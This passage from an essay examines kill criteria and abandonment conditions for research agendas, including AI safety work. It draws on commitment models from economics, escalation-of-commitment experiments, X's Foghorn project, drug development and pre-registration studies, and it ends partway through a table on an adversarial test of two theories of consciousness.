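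Futility rules can be binding or non-binding. If a rule is binding, statisticians can count on weak trials stopping, so they can slightly relax the threshold for success. If a board then ignores the rule, weak trials continue under the relaxed threshold, which *The adaptive designs CONSORT extension (ACE) statement* warns produces extra false positives. If the rule is non-binding, statisticians set the threshold as though nobody would obey the rule, so overruling it doesn't cause this problem. An agenda's backers who want the right to overrule their own condition could likewise set a standard for success that would still be demanding if they never stopped.

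### Comparing a rule with a later judge

A simple formula shows when giving up that right is worthwhile. Suppose that, on today's evidence, the best time to end an agenda is month 24. Later events will shift the best date by e months, where e is unpredictable and averages zero. Its variance, the average of e², is σ². Let the loss from stopping at the wrong time be the square of the error in months, so a six-month error is four times as bad as a three-month one.

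A team that follows a rule to stop at month 24 will miss the best date by e. A later judge can see e, but if the judge is attached to the agenda and always stays b months too long, the judge misses by b. The average losses are:

- fixed rule: σ²
- later judge: b²

So the rule does better only when b² exceeds σ². If events typically move the best date by three months and the judge stays six months too long, the rule's loss is 9 and the judge's is 36, so the team should commit to the rule. If the field is changing so fast that events typically move the date by ten months, the rule's loss is 100 and the same judge's is still 36. This is the argument for flexibility, which Anthropic has made about its own safety policy. Orphanides (1999) reached a similar conclusion in a model of monetary policy. If discretion made policy more flexible, a rule was best only in certain circumstances.

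The formula understates a rule's loss if the people who write it are biased too. If the backers choose month 29 because they want the agenda to survive, the rule's loss rises by 25. In the first case, that brings it to 34, only slightly below the judge's 36. The formula also assumes that people will keep to the rule, and experimenters have tested whether they do.

Rules also work less well the further ahead people set them. If unforeseen events add 9 to the variance each year, a rule set one year ahead loses 9 and one set five years ahead loses 45, which is more than the biased judge loses. Backers who expect their field to change should therefore write conditions that last a year or two and replace them before the next results come in.

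An outside judge may be the safest choice when nobody knows how fast the field will move. Suppose the outsider continues the agenda only two months too long on average, but knows less about the work, which adds random errors with a variance of 9. The outsider's loss is 4 + 9 = 13 in both cases, which is slightly higher than the rule's loss in the slow field and far lower in the fast one.

### Binding oneself

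The philosopher Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him steer towards the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him. In the formula's terms, he expected a large bias and few surprises. An agenda's backers are in a similar position if they already know which excuses they will find convincing in two years.

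The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator who cannot back down may get better terms, because the other side has to take that into account. Binding oneself can therefore be useful for its effect on other people, even for someone with no weakness of will.

In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed that a government can have reason to fix a rule in advance even if it is well informed and wants what its citizens want. Fischer (1988) explains that discretion had previously seemed at least as good as any rule, since a government could always choose the policy that the rule would have required. Kydland and Prescott's example is a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people do build there, the government's best response is to pay for dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the government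 pays. Each decision is sensible when the government makes it, but the result is worse than if the government could have ruled out flood protection from the start. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Patents work in the same way. Once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it, but people would have little reason to invent if governments routinely withdrew protection at that point. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and suggested making the rules slow to change except in emergencies. For example, they proposed that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that would take effect only after two years.

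The argument applies only to abandonment conditions where people anticipate the decision. A laboratory's promise to give up on probes won't make a probe detect more lies, so for a purely scientific question like this, the main reason to bind oneself is Elster's. But people respond to a company's promise to delay a model until its safeguards are ready. If the staff expect managers to release the model anyway, they have less reason to finish the safeguards on time, and when the date arrives the managers may find a delay very expensive. The same problem arises for a funder whose grantees expect an extension.

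### Escaping at a price

A commitment that can never be set aside will sometimes lead to disaster, but it hardly binds people who can set it aside freely. Lohmann (1992), in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*, studied a compromise in which setting the commitment aside carries a penalty. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps average inflation low, but the banker responds too little to economic shocks. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. The banker can ignore this threat after an ordinary shock, because dismissal wouldn't be worth the penalty, but gives way after an extreme shock, when it would be.

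An abandonment condition can have a similar escape clause, but overruling the condition to continue longer helps only when new facts move the best stopping date by more than the backers tend to overstay. Suppose the backers who stay six months too long have a rule to stop at month 24. If new facts move the best date to month 28, they will want to continue until month 34 and will miss the best date by six months, when the rule would have missed it by only four. If new facts move the best date to month 34, they will continue until month 40 and again miss by six months, but the rule would have missed by ten.

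The penalty should therefore be just high enough to deter the backers from continuing past month 24 when the surprise is six months or less. With a surprise of exactly six months, the best date is month 30, but the backers think it is month 36. They believe that stopping at month 24 would be a 12-month error with a loss of 144, so the penalty should be 144 in the formula's units. It should not apply to stopping early, because the backers are already too reluctant to do that.

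Nobody could calculate so exactly how hard it should be to override the rule for a real agenda, but the backers could agree that to get more time they must give up part of their budget or persuade an outside panel that circumstances have changed. A requirement to publish an explanation is easier to meet, and may deter only people who care what their critics think.

People are also less willing to commit when breaking the commitment carries a heavy penalty. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the losses from breaking a promise as a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments. A laboratory that would have to give up a third of its budget to get an extra year might not write an abandonment condition at all, or might write one so vague that it is never triggered.

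## Do kill criteria make people stop failing projects?

A stopping rule set in advance can work better than later judgment only if people follow it. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested whether people do, usually by giving participants bad news about an imaginary company and more money to spend.

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the organisational psychologist Barry Staw tested whether people put more money into a failing choice when they had made it themselves. He asked 240 business students to play an executive at a company with falling profits. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million for research and development, read how both had done over the next five years, and then divided another $20 million between them. Others divided only the $20 million, after reading that an earlier executive had made the first choice. Students whose own choice had turned out badly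 gave that division about $13 million on average, while the previously chosen division averaged less than $10 million in every other group.

Students who inherited a failing choice gave the struggling division less money than students who had made the choice themselves, though both groups saw the same figures. The division may have needed the money, but that doesn't explain why one group gave more. Staw concluded that the students who gave more were trying to justify their first decision, and this became the standard explanation for escalation of commitment.

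Attempts to repeat the experiment have had uneven results. In the mid-1980s, Singer and Singer reran the version in which students had themselves made the choice that later failed. Their 96 participants gave the failing division only 46 per cent of the money, compared with about 65 per cent in Staw's study. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a database of replications, lists two more attempts, one that failed and one with mixed results. So supporters of kill criteria shouldn't assume that every team stays with a failing project too long.

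### Limits people set for themselves

Staw gave his students no rule for stopping. Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin tested spending limits in *Factors Affecting Withdrawal from an Escalating Conflict* (1979). Their participants received a small stake and could spend it bit by bit while hoping for a jackpot. Some decided beforehand how much they would spend, and either kept the limit to themselves or told the experimenter. Those who told the experimenter tended to stop sooner. People also spent less when they had to choose each time to continue than when the spending continued until they stopped it. This is some support for making an agenda's funding lapse unless somebody renews it.

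People can also obey a limit too strictly. In *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995), Chip Heath gave participants a series of investment decisions, some with real money. He found that people tend to set a mental budget for a project and stop when their spending reaches it, even if the next payment would bring in more than it costs. For example, someone who has used up a $100 budget might refuse to spend $10 more for a certain return of $30. Participants were likely to overspend only when they had not set a budget or could not easily track their spending. A spending limit therefore makes a poor kill criterion on its own, because how much a team has spent is a poor guide to whether the next year's work is worthwhile.

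Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several remedies in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). Business students chose whether an imaginary brewery should promote an alcohol-free beer or a light one, learned that their choice was selling badly, and then decided how much more to spend on it. Three remedies reduced the spending. One was a set of minimum targets, with the understanding that missing them would lead to a change of policy. Another was telling students that the experimenters would judge their reasoning, not the beer's sales. The third was making a bad result less threatening to them. The study measured how much the students spent, so it shows that targets made them more cautious but not that they followed the targets exactly.

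Results with senior executives were less encouraging. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, 1997) asked executives to decide whether to continue a failing product launch, and tested five ways of helping them stop. Better information made little difference, and having executives write and commit to their own stopping rule at launch didn't help much either. A rule already fixed by someone else worked better, and handing the decision to a new person worked slightly better still. None of the five completely removed the bias toward continuing.

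This finding is awkward for AI safety because an agenda's backers are the people most likely to write its abandonment condition. It also doesn't show whether the executives wrote rules that were too easy to pass or wrote sensible rules and then overruled them. Having an outsider set the threshold would help with lenient rules, and having one decide whether the project has met it would help with overruling. Backers who don't know which weakness they have should use outsiders for both.

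### The near miss

A rule can even make people more likely to continue. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, gave 128 MBA students a case about a company that makes emission valves for cars. Half played the manager who had launched a new valve, and half took over the decision from someone else. Some students had a rule to stop if the valve's market share fell below 25 per cent, while others had no rule. The share was 25.25 per cent after one year and 23.75 per cent after two. Of the students whose rule had just been broken, 72.6 per cent voted to continue, compared with 50.8 per cent of those without a rule.

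In a second experiment with 129 students, the rule told them to end the project if its share fell below 10 per cent, and the share fell to 9.5. Again, most of those with the rule continued. The percentages who voted to continue in each group were:

| Who decided | Minimum share | With the rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager who launched it | 25% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| A newcomer | 25% | 68.8% | 35.5% |
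| The manager who launched it | 10% | 65% | 60% |
| A newcomer | 10% | 56% | 25% |

The rule made little difference to the managers who had launched the valve, most of whom continued with or without it. It made the newcomers much less willing to stop, though without a rule they were the group most willing to do so. Liang attributes this to the minimum becoming a goal in itself. Students without a rule compared 23.75 per cent with the company's original plan and thought the product was in trouble, while students with the rule thought it had almost reached its target. Those with the rule also rated the same performance as less bad and thought the company more likely to meet its objective.

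The groups were small (about 30 people each in the first experiment), and the participants were students with nothing at stake. Every valve also missed its minimum narrowly. Liang therefore can't show how far below the minimum a result must fall before people start to follow the rule, and a rule may still work well when a project fails badly. But a probe that catches 89 per cent of lies when its condition requires 90 also misses narrowly, and its backers would probably call it nearly there. Researchers could guard against this by restating the original goal next to the minimum and stating in advance that a result just below the minimum counts as a failure.

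### Bringing in someone new

In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) found that managers escalated mainly because those who started out optimistic gave their early beliefs too much weight when bad news came. Managers didn't need to have made the first decision to do this. The study separately varied their involvement in the launch, their early optimism and how badly the product did, and measured their beliefs before and after the bad news. The results count against Staw's view that people escalate to justify their own decisions, which would make a new decision maker an almost complete cure.

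A newcomer can acquire that optimism by reading the original business plan. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky found in *Vicarious Entrapment* that new decision makers also put more into a failing programme if they had taken the first decision maker's perspective or depended on that person. A panel of the backers' former colleagues may therefore be less independent than it looks. Showing the panel the results before the backers tell it the agenda's history would probably help, although these experiments did not test that.

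Most of this evidence comes from people reading about imaginary firms. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions for the Management*, Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tried separating the first decision from the later one in a working organisation and found that it helped only under some conditions. More fundamentally, Gwern argues in *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* that many supposed sunk-cost errors are not errors, and that the convincing examples come from organisations and probably have causes other than individual psychology, such as competition. If so, experiments that give one person a case study leave out much of what keeps real projects going.

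### Gates in real companies

Many companies use stage gates to decide whether to continue with a new product. Stage-Gate, a firm that promotes the method, describes it as a roadmap from idea to launch. A team works on the product for one stage, such as design or testing, and then presents its results at a gate, where managers decide whether to pay for the next stage. The method appeals to companies because they can try many ideas cheaply and spend heavily only on those that pass the gates.

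In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) studied stage gates, the reviews at which a company can stop a project, at the former phone maker Sony Ericsson. In the early stages, people knew too little about the market to disprove a project's business case. Better information was available later, but by then they were concentrating on finishing the phone and tended not to update the business case. When someone did lower the forecast, the project attracted more attention inside the company, which seemed to make managers less likely to end it. A second company showed the same pattern. The study had no similar companies without gates for comparison, so it can't show that gates make people more likely to continue failing projects, but passing several gates is weak evidence that a project is healthy.

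Teams can have formal gates and still lack a kill criterion. Liang cites a study by Sarangee and colleagues in which no product team reported using a stopping rule to limit escalation.

A gate specifies what a project must achieve before it moves on, but a project that never quite gets there can stay in the same stage for years. Annie Duke's "states and dates" form of kill criterion helps prevent this by pairing the state a project must reach with a deadline. For example, "the battery must hold its charge for a week by June, or we stop" makes slow progress a reason to quit.

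Teams can weaken even a dated criterion by doing the easy work first. In an interview with Deloitte, Duke explains a saying from X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative technology, about a project to train a monkey to perform on a pedestal. Building the pedestal is useless if nobody can train the monkey, and the team learns nothing from it because everyone already knows how to build one. It also makes quitting harder, because the team can point to the pedestal when the monkey proves difficult. Teams at X are therefore meant to try training the monkey first.

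### Foghorn

X followed this advice with Project Foghorn, an attempt to make liquid fuel from carbon dioxide in seawater. Burning the fuel would not add to global warming, because the carbon dioxide it released was already in circulation. In the summer of 2013, someone at X read a paper on the process by the scientist Matthew Eisaman. Kathy Hannun volunteered to lead the project, and Eisaman took leave from his job to join it.

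Hannun's team agreed to stop trying to turn seawater into fuel if it couldn't get the production cost down to $5 for the equivalent of a gallon of petrol within five years (*Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel*, 2016). The team chose $5 because the most expensive petrol markets, such as Scandinavia, would have paid about $8 at the time, and it set aside $3 of that for distribution, marketing and profit.

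The team could make fuel in the laboratory quite early, but half of its work was estimating what the fuel would cost at scale. A chemical engineer on the team, who had modelled costs at oil refineries, made sure that the estimates included maintenance, labour, taxes and overheads. This was important because the kill criterion depended on a forecast, and enthusiasts could have met the target on paper by leaving out a few costs.

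The team's cost forecasts rose as it learned more about extracting carbon dioxide and making hydrogen. According to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*, the team first expected production to cost $5 to $6 a gallon, but after two years the estimate was closer to $15. With the same $3 for other costs, the fuel would have sold for $18, more than twice what buyers in the most expensive markets would pay. By then, petrol had also fallen to about $3 a gallon.

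Hannun had expected to recognise the moment to stop, but found it hard to tell which flaws were fatal. The team kept asking whether a breakthrough was close, and whether great inventors were simply the ones who persisted. She told The New York Times that the team could probably have reached its target, but that it would have taken 15 to 20 years (*They Promised Us Jet Packs. They Promised the Bosses Profit*, 2016). She recommended ending the project, and it ended at a staff meeting in January 2016. Everyone on the team got a bonus, and Hannun was later promoted. X says in *The Foghorn Collection* that it published the research so that others could continue it.

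Foghorn is a good example of a team keeping to a kill criterion. The project's leader, Hannun, wanted to continue, but the team left the target at $5 and stopped more than two years before the deadline because it expected to miss it. Stopping on a forecast, as a futility rule does in a clinical trial, saved money. It also required Hannun to judge how likely a breakthrough was, which she would not have had to do if the team had waited until 2018.

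However, this case doesn't show that the criterion caused the decision. A production cost of $15 would have looked hopeless even without a rule, and it made the decision easier than a cost of $5.50 would have. Hannun says another reason for stopping was that X was a poor place for the early-stage research the fuel still needed. The team also had unusually little to lose by admitting defeat. Astro Teller, who runs X, told the newspaper that employees will not volunteer to end their own projects unless they can get a bonus or a promotion for it.

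Foghorn is also a story that X likes to tell. Fortune (2016) reports Teller's accounts of other projects that X ended, including an automated vertical farm that couldn't grow staple crops well and a cargo airship whose prototype would have cost $200 million. Alphabet's work on wind turbines attached to kites lasted much longer, and Input's *Google X is cutting ties with energy kite company Makani* reports that Alphabet withdrew after seven years to cut costs. Finding out how well X's criteria work would require a full list of its projects, with the criteria each team set and the date each project stopped.

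Nobody knows whether Foghorn would have succeeded with more time. By the end of 2025, researchers had built a laboratory system that removes carbon dioxide from simulated seawater with 56 per cent less electricity than the usual method. This is real progress, but making the fuel would also require cheap hydrogen, and the advance came long after the team's five-year deadline. The timing fits Hannun's estimate of 15 to 20 years better than the hope of an early breakthrough.

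### Drug companies

Drug companies have strong reasons to stop failing projects early, since most drugs fail and each phase of testing usually costs more than the one before, but they often don't. In *Why Is It Hard to Terminate Failing Projects in Pharmaceutical R&D?* (2015), Richard Peck and colleagues argue that the way companies are organised and ordinary human biases favour moving a drug forward over finding out whether it works. A team that expects credit for reaching the next phase has little reason to run the experiment most likely to end the project. The article is a commentary by people who know the industry, and its explanation is plausible, but it doesn't measure how often this happens.

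In *Organizational Scope and Investment* (2004), Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein followed 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. They compared drugs from large, established companies with drugs from small companies that had never brought one to market. The small companies were more likely to move a drug from phase one, which mainly tests safety, to phase two, which looks for signs that it works. But their drugs did much worse in phase two and were less likely to reach phase three or win approval.

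Guedj and Scharfstein think that managers of small companies were reluctant to give up their only viable drug. The pattern was stronger in small companies with plenty of cash to continue. A large company can move its scientists to another drug, as X moved Hannun to another project, while a company with one product may have to close. Other differences between the two kinds of company might explain the pattern, and the study doesn't show which companies had written kill criteria. But it suggests that a criterion will have little effect on people who have no other work to move to. A research group founded to pursue a single safety agenda is in the same position as the company with one drug, and its funder could help by promising to support the staff in other work if they stop.

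AstraZeneca's reform looks like the best evidence that a company can learn to stop failing projects. In 2011, after several years of poor results, it began to judge each project by five questions: whether it had the right biological target, whether the drug reached the right tissue, whether the drug was safe enough, whether the company had identified the right patients, and whether the drug had commercial potential. Managers also encouraged scientists to look for the truth about a drug and not just for reasons to advance it. Paul Morgan and colleagues report in *Impact of a Five-Dimensional Framework on R&D Productivity at AstraZeneca* (2018) that 4 per cent of drugs chosen for development in 2005–2010 successfully completed phase III trials, compared with 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

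The improvement is large, but a company can raise its success rate without producing any more medicines. Suppose a company chooses 100 drugs for development and four succeed. If it had discarded 79 of the failures before choosing, four out of 21 would have succeeded, which is also 19 per cent. This would have saved a great deal of money. But a company that discards so many drugs may also discard some that would have worked, and its success rate would not count them. AstraZeneca also changed how it chose biological targets and tested safety, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from stopping projects. The people who reported the improvement also worked for the company.

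### Funders who rewrite the milestones

ARPA-E, a US government agency that funds risky energy research, gives its programme directors unusual power over projects after they begin. Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney's *Know When to Fold 'Em* (2020) uses the agency's internal records to describe how this works. Directors agree milestones with each team and review its progress regularly. If the work goes badly, or an unexpected result opens a better route, they can rewrite the milestones, change the budget, move the end date or cancel the project.

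Directors who rewrite a milestone halfway through a project may sometimes be excusing failure, but they have less reason to protect the team because they can spend the money on other projects. A funder can also remove part of a programme and keep the rest, as the British agency ARIA did with its Safeguarded AI programme. This flexibility makes the results hard to interpret. Directors change projects because they have noticed something about them, so a difference in outcomes between changed and unchanged projects doesn't show whether the changes helped.

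None of these field studies can show what would have happened to the projects that managers ended. Managers see the outcomes only of projects they continue, so they learn which failures they should have ended sooner but seldom learn which of the ended projects would have succeeded. A large funder could correct for this by letting a few randomly chosen projects continue after they miss their criteria. That would be expensive, but if almost all of them failed, the funder would have good evidence that its criteria were not too strict.

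### Do criteria favour safe projects?

Kill criteria may also change which projects people start. A team that must meet a numerical target by a deadline has reason to pick a project that can meet it, and to avoid questions whose answers are hard to measure. The Project Production Institute's *Stage Gate* argues that teams under a rigid gate system often focus on passing the next gate and lose sight of the final goal. Liang's students did something similar when they treated the minimum market share as the target.

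Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso found evidence for patience in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished biologists funded by grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The institute funds people for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while the grants are usually shorter and pay for a defined project. The institute's scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate. But the institute chooses scientists for their promise, and statistical matching can't fully correct for that. It also reviews them and stops funding some, so the study is better evidence against early and narrow kill criteria than against having kill criteria at all.

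A laboratory experiment comes closer to testing kill criteria. In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) had people run a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Participants could slightly adjust a strategy that already worked fairly well, or try a new location and recipe, which would probably lose money at first but might turn out much better. They explored more, and found better strategies, when their pay depended only on profits in the last ten rounds. They explored less when the experimenters threatened to end the game early for anyone whose first ten rounds went badly, though a payment to those who had to stop reduced this effect.

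Ederer and Manso's experiment supports the objection, since the threat of an early end made people more cautious. But it also supports X's practice of paying a bonus to teams that stop, because people who lose little when a project ends are more willing to start a risky one. X still took on Foghorn, its attempt to turn seawater into petrol, under a kill criterion that was strict and easy to measure. A team could collect a bonus by starting something hopeless and giving it up, so X would have to pay only for projects that had seemed worth trying at the start.

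Criteria can also set a deadline for learning something instead of for succeeding. *New Product Governance in a Time-Compressed World*, an article from the product developers' association PDMA, argues that gates should help teams learn as fast as possible. To meet a criterion of this kind, a team would have to settle its most important uncertainty by the deadline, and a surprising answer would count as progress.

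That is only a partial reply, because Foghorn had a market price to use. The team could compare the agreed value of a gallon of fuel with a modeled estimate of what it would cost to make. A laboratory working on lie detection has no such number, and if it needs one quickly, it may choose its probe's score on whatever set of lies is easiest to collect. By X's reasoning, raising that score is the easy part (the pedestal), and the hard part (the monkey) is finding examples of strategic deception that other researchers accept as genuine. The laboratory's first deadline should therefore be for finding those examples.

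## Does pre-registration stop scientists from moving the goalposts?

The Foghorn team could hardly argue about what $5 a gallon meant, but scientists often have more room to decide afterwards what counts as success. Suppose a researcher tests whether a drug changes blood pressure in either direction. Blood pressure falls, but the p-value is 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. If the researcher claims to have expected a fall all along and tests only for that, the same data give a p-value of 0.04. Researchers who make this switch whenever it helps double their rate of false alarms, from 5 to 10 per cent.

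This is an example of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result. Researchers can also change the question. Some hypothesise after the results are known (HARKing), which means they find a pattern in the data and write it up as though they had predicted it. Others switch outcomes. For example, they might plan to judge a treatment by the number of deaths, then report days in hospital because that result looked better. Readers usually can't detect any of this from the finished article alone.

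Pre-registration gives readers a plan to compare with the published article. A good plan states what the researchers will measure, how many people they will recruit, which data they will exclude and which statistical test they will use to judge the result. They put the plan in a public registry before collecting the data and link to it from the article.

Pre-registration does not stop researchers from switching to a test with better-looking results, but it lets other people notice the switch, provided that the plan is specific and somebody reads it. Many plans are too vague to rule much out, and surveys suggest that few researchers read other people's plans. Pre-registration also does little about publication bias, which arises because researchers are less likely to submit negative results and journals are less likely to accept them.

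### Accepting an article before the results exist

Registered Reports deal with publication bias by starting peer review before there are any data. Reviewers judge whether the question matters and whether the study could answer it, and they can ask for changes. After the study, reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the data support the conclusions, but they can't reject the article because the result is negative.

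Nosek and Lakens (2014), in *Registered Reports*, describe a special issue of the journal *Social Psychology* that used registered reports to repeat well-known experiments. The editors received 36 outlines, invited 24 full proposals and accepted 14. Where possible, they asked one of the original researchers to review the plan. When two teams recruited far fewer people than they had promised, the editors made them collect more data before accepting their articles, a power that no one holds under ordinary pre-registration.

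Early review also changes what reviewers gain from criticising a study. Once the results are in, reviewers who dislike them can nearly always find a flaw in the method, which Nosek and Lakens call "critiquing after the results are known". Defenders of an original finding have to be more careful when they review a replication before its results exist. If they insist that the finding appears only under a long list of conditions, they protect it from a failed replication but also make it look trivial.

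A funder could use the same procedure for an abandonment condition. Before the work began, the agenda's supporters and critics would review the test that decides its future, and the funder would promise to treat a clear failure as a good result. X's bonuses for teams that end their own projects have a similar purpose.

### Do the results change?

The most striking evidence for Registered Reports comes from *An Excess of Positive Results*, in which Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared all 71 they could find in psychology with a random sample of 152 standard articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 per cent of the standard articles but only 44 per cent of the Registered Reports.

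Some of this gap may be due to selection, since researchers may choose a Registered Report when they doubt an effect and want to be sure of publishing a negative result. More than half of the reports repeated earlier studies, often because somebody doubted them, and 39 per cent of those were positive. But among the 30 reports that tested original hypotheses, only 50 per cent were positive. Even if those researchers had chosen unusually risky ideas, the 96 per cent rate in the standard literature is hard to believe, because psychologists would have to be right about nearly every hypothesis they test and also run studies large enough to show it.

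Ordinary pre-registration has a weaker record. Van den Akker and colleagues took 193 psychology studies that had earned a pre-registration prize or badge, excluding Registered Reports, and matched each with a study on a similar topic from the same year that had not been pre-registered. On average, 69 per cent of results in the pre-registered studies were positive, compared with 68 per cent in the others. Effects were somewhat smaller in the pre-registered studies, but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

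The pre-registered studies did look better planned. Of these, 55 per cent included a calculation of how many participants they needed, compared with 23 per cent of the other studies, and the median sample was 216 people instead of 116. This may be because registry forms ask how researchers chose their sample size, or because careful researchers are more likely to pre-register.

These two comparisons conflict less than they seem to. A pre-registered study with a disappointing result can still go unpublished, and van den Akker and colleagues could count only the published ones. A journal accepts a Registered Report before anyone knows the result, and reviewers have already made its plan less vague. The two teams also counted different results. Scheel and her colleagues took the first hypothesis in each article, which is often the one the researchers most wanted to support. Van den Akker's team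 included many minor results as well, which probably explains why even the ordinary studies in their sample were positive only 68 per cent of the time.

The second comparison is also consistent with a moderate effect. Its 99 per cent confidence interval allows for a true rate among pre-registered studies of about 55 to 79 per cent. So pre-registration may still reduce p-hacking, but any effect on published results was too small for a study of this size to detect.

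Brodeur and colleagues examined nearly 16,000 test results from randomised trials in economics and found that registering a trial did little by itself to reduce p-hacking. Registered trials that also had a detailed, published analysis plan showed fewer signs of it. This fits the view that a plan has to be specific to constrain researchers, although economists who write detailed plans may also be more careful in other ways.

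Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists think its effects don't exist, so nearly every positive result should be a false alarm. In the 1970s, decades before mainstream psychology did so, a journal in the field began accepting studies before their results were known. Wiseman and Watt (2026) report in *Study preregistration* that these early Registered Reports contained fewer significant results than the field's ordinary articles. The difference is hard to explain by saying that the other researchers studied effects that were more likely to be real.

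The largest change followed the registration of medical trials. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit. Only 2 of the 25 published after 2000 showed one, when researchers had to register trials and name their main outcome in advance.

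That is a fall from 57 to 8 per cent, but other things changed besides registration. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which made it harder for a new drug to improve on it, and researchers may already have tested the most promising drugs. The study covered only 55 trials and had no comparison group, so it can't separate these explanations. It does show how different a field's record can look once researchers have to say in advance what would count as success.

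### Do researchers keep to their plans?

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (*Comparing dream to reality*, 2021) compared every article that earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science* between February 2015 and November 2017 with its pre-registered plan. Only two of the 27 studies followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all of its departures, 15 disclosed some, and nine disclosed none. Many departures were probably harmless, but a reader who trusted the badge would not have known about them.

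In a larger check, van den Akker and colleagues compared the hypotheses in 459 pre-registrations with those in the published articles. About half of the studies left out a hypothesis they had registered, more than half added one, and nearly a fifth changed a hypothesis's direction. If researchers were mainly moving the goalposts, the added and altered hypotheses should have been statistically significant more often than unchanged ones. The team did not find good evidence of this, so carelessness may explain much of the mismatch. But they had too little data to draw a conclusion about the omitted hypotheses, where researchers would be most likely to hide a failure.

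The 193-pair comparison contains an example of how to depart from a plan. After registering their plan, van den Akker's team realised they should exclude hypotheses that predicted no effect, because there was no equivalent for the other studies. They explained the change and reported the analysis with and without those hypotheses, and the results were practically the same.

Registration has a longer history in medicine, where leading journals have required it since 2005. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked new trials in five of these journals and sent a correction letter whenever the reported outcomes didn't match the registered ones. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that, across the 67 trials in *COMPare*, researchers left out 354 specified outcomes and added 357 new ones without saying so.

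Goldacre's team sent letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report such changes. Their editors could have compared each article with its registry entry before publishing it, as the volunteers did afterwards, but they mostly didn't. An abandonment condition would probably be ignored too if nobody had the job of checking it.

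Even leading advocates of pre-registration have described an analysis as pre-registered when it was not. In 2023 Protzko and colleagues, including Brian Nosek, reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and then replicated them 86 per cent of the time. They credited large samples, pre-registration and openness about methods. They also said that they had pre-registered their analyses, but Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer found that they had not pre-registered the main one. The laboratories had registered their individual experiments, but they had designed the overall project to test whether effects shrink when experiments are repeated. The high replication rate became the main finding later.

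The journal retracted the article in September 2024. Its editors cited the missing pre-registration, the choice of measures after the authors had seen data, and misstatements about what the project was designed to test. The authors agreed that they had described the pre-registration wrongly but disputed the other concerns. Pre-registration did not stop the authors from changing the question, but the dated plans helped the critics show that the question had changed.

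In this case, the researchers had a plan for each experiment but had not settled in advance the claim that mattered, which was about all the experiments together. A laboratory working on an AI safety agenda could likewise pre-register all its probe experiments and still decide only at the end what the series had been meant to show.

### Two theories of consciousness

One group of neuroscientists tried to set the terms for judging whole theories in advance. In 2018 they began planning an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design a test together and neutral researchers carry it out. Lucia Melloni, one of its leaders, told The New York Times (2025) that scientists "are not incentivized to kill our own ideas".

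Global neuronal workspace theory, developed by Stanislas Dehaene and others, holds that we become conscious of something when a network that includes the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, broadcasts it widely. Integrated information theory, developed by Giulio Tononi and others, identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts affect one another as a whole, and its supporters expect to find it mainly towards the back of the brain. In *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the predictions that both camps endorsed and set out which results would support a theory, challenge it or count as a failure.

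In the first experiment, 256 people looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for between half a second and a second and a half. Researchers who belonged to neither camp recorded their brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors and, in patients awaiting epilepsy surgery, electrodes inside the skull. The results appeared in *Nature*, where Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, compared them with three main predictions:

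| Question | Workspace theory | Integrated information theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain hold what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex must carry it | The back of the brain carries it, and prefrontal data add nothing | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably showed which way a face was turned |
| What happens while an image stays on screen? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | A prefrontal burst at the start but not at the end, and some lasting activity at the back |
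| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex, briefly, with areas specialised for faces or objects | Early visual areas, throughout, with those specialised areas | The registered measure supported neither |

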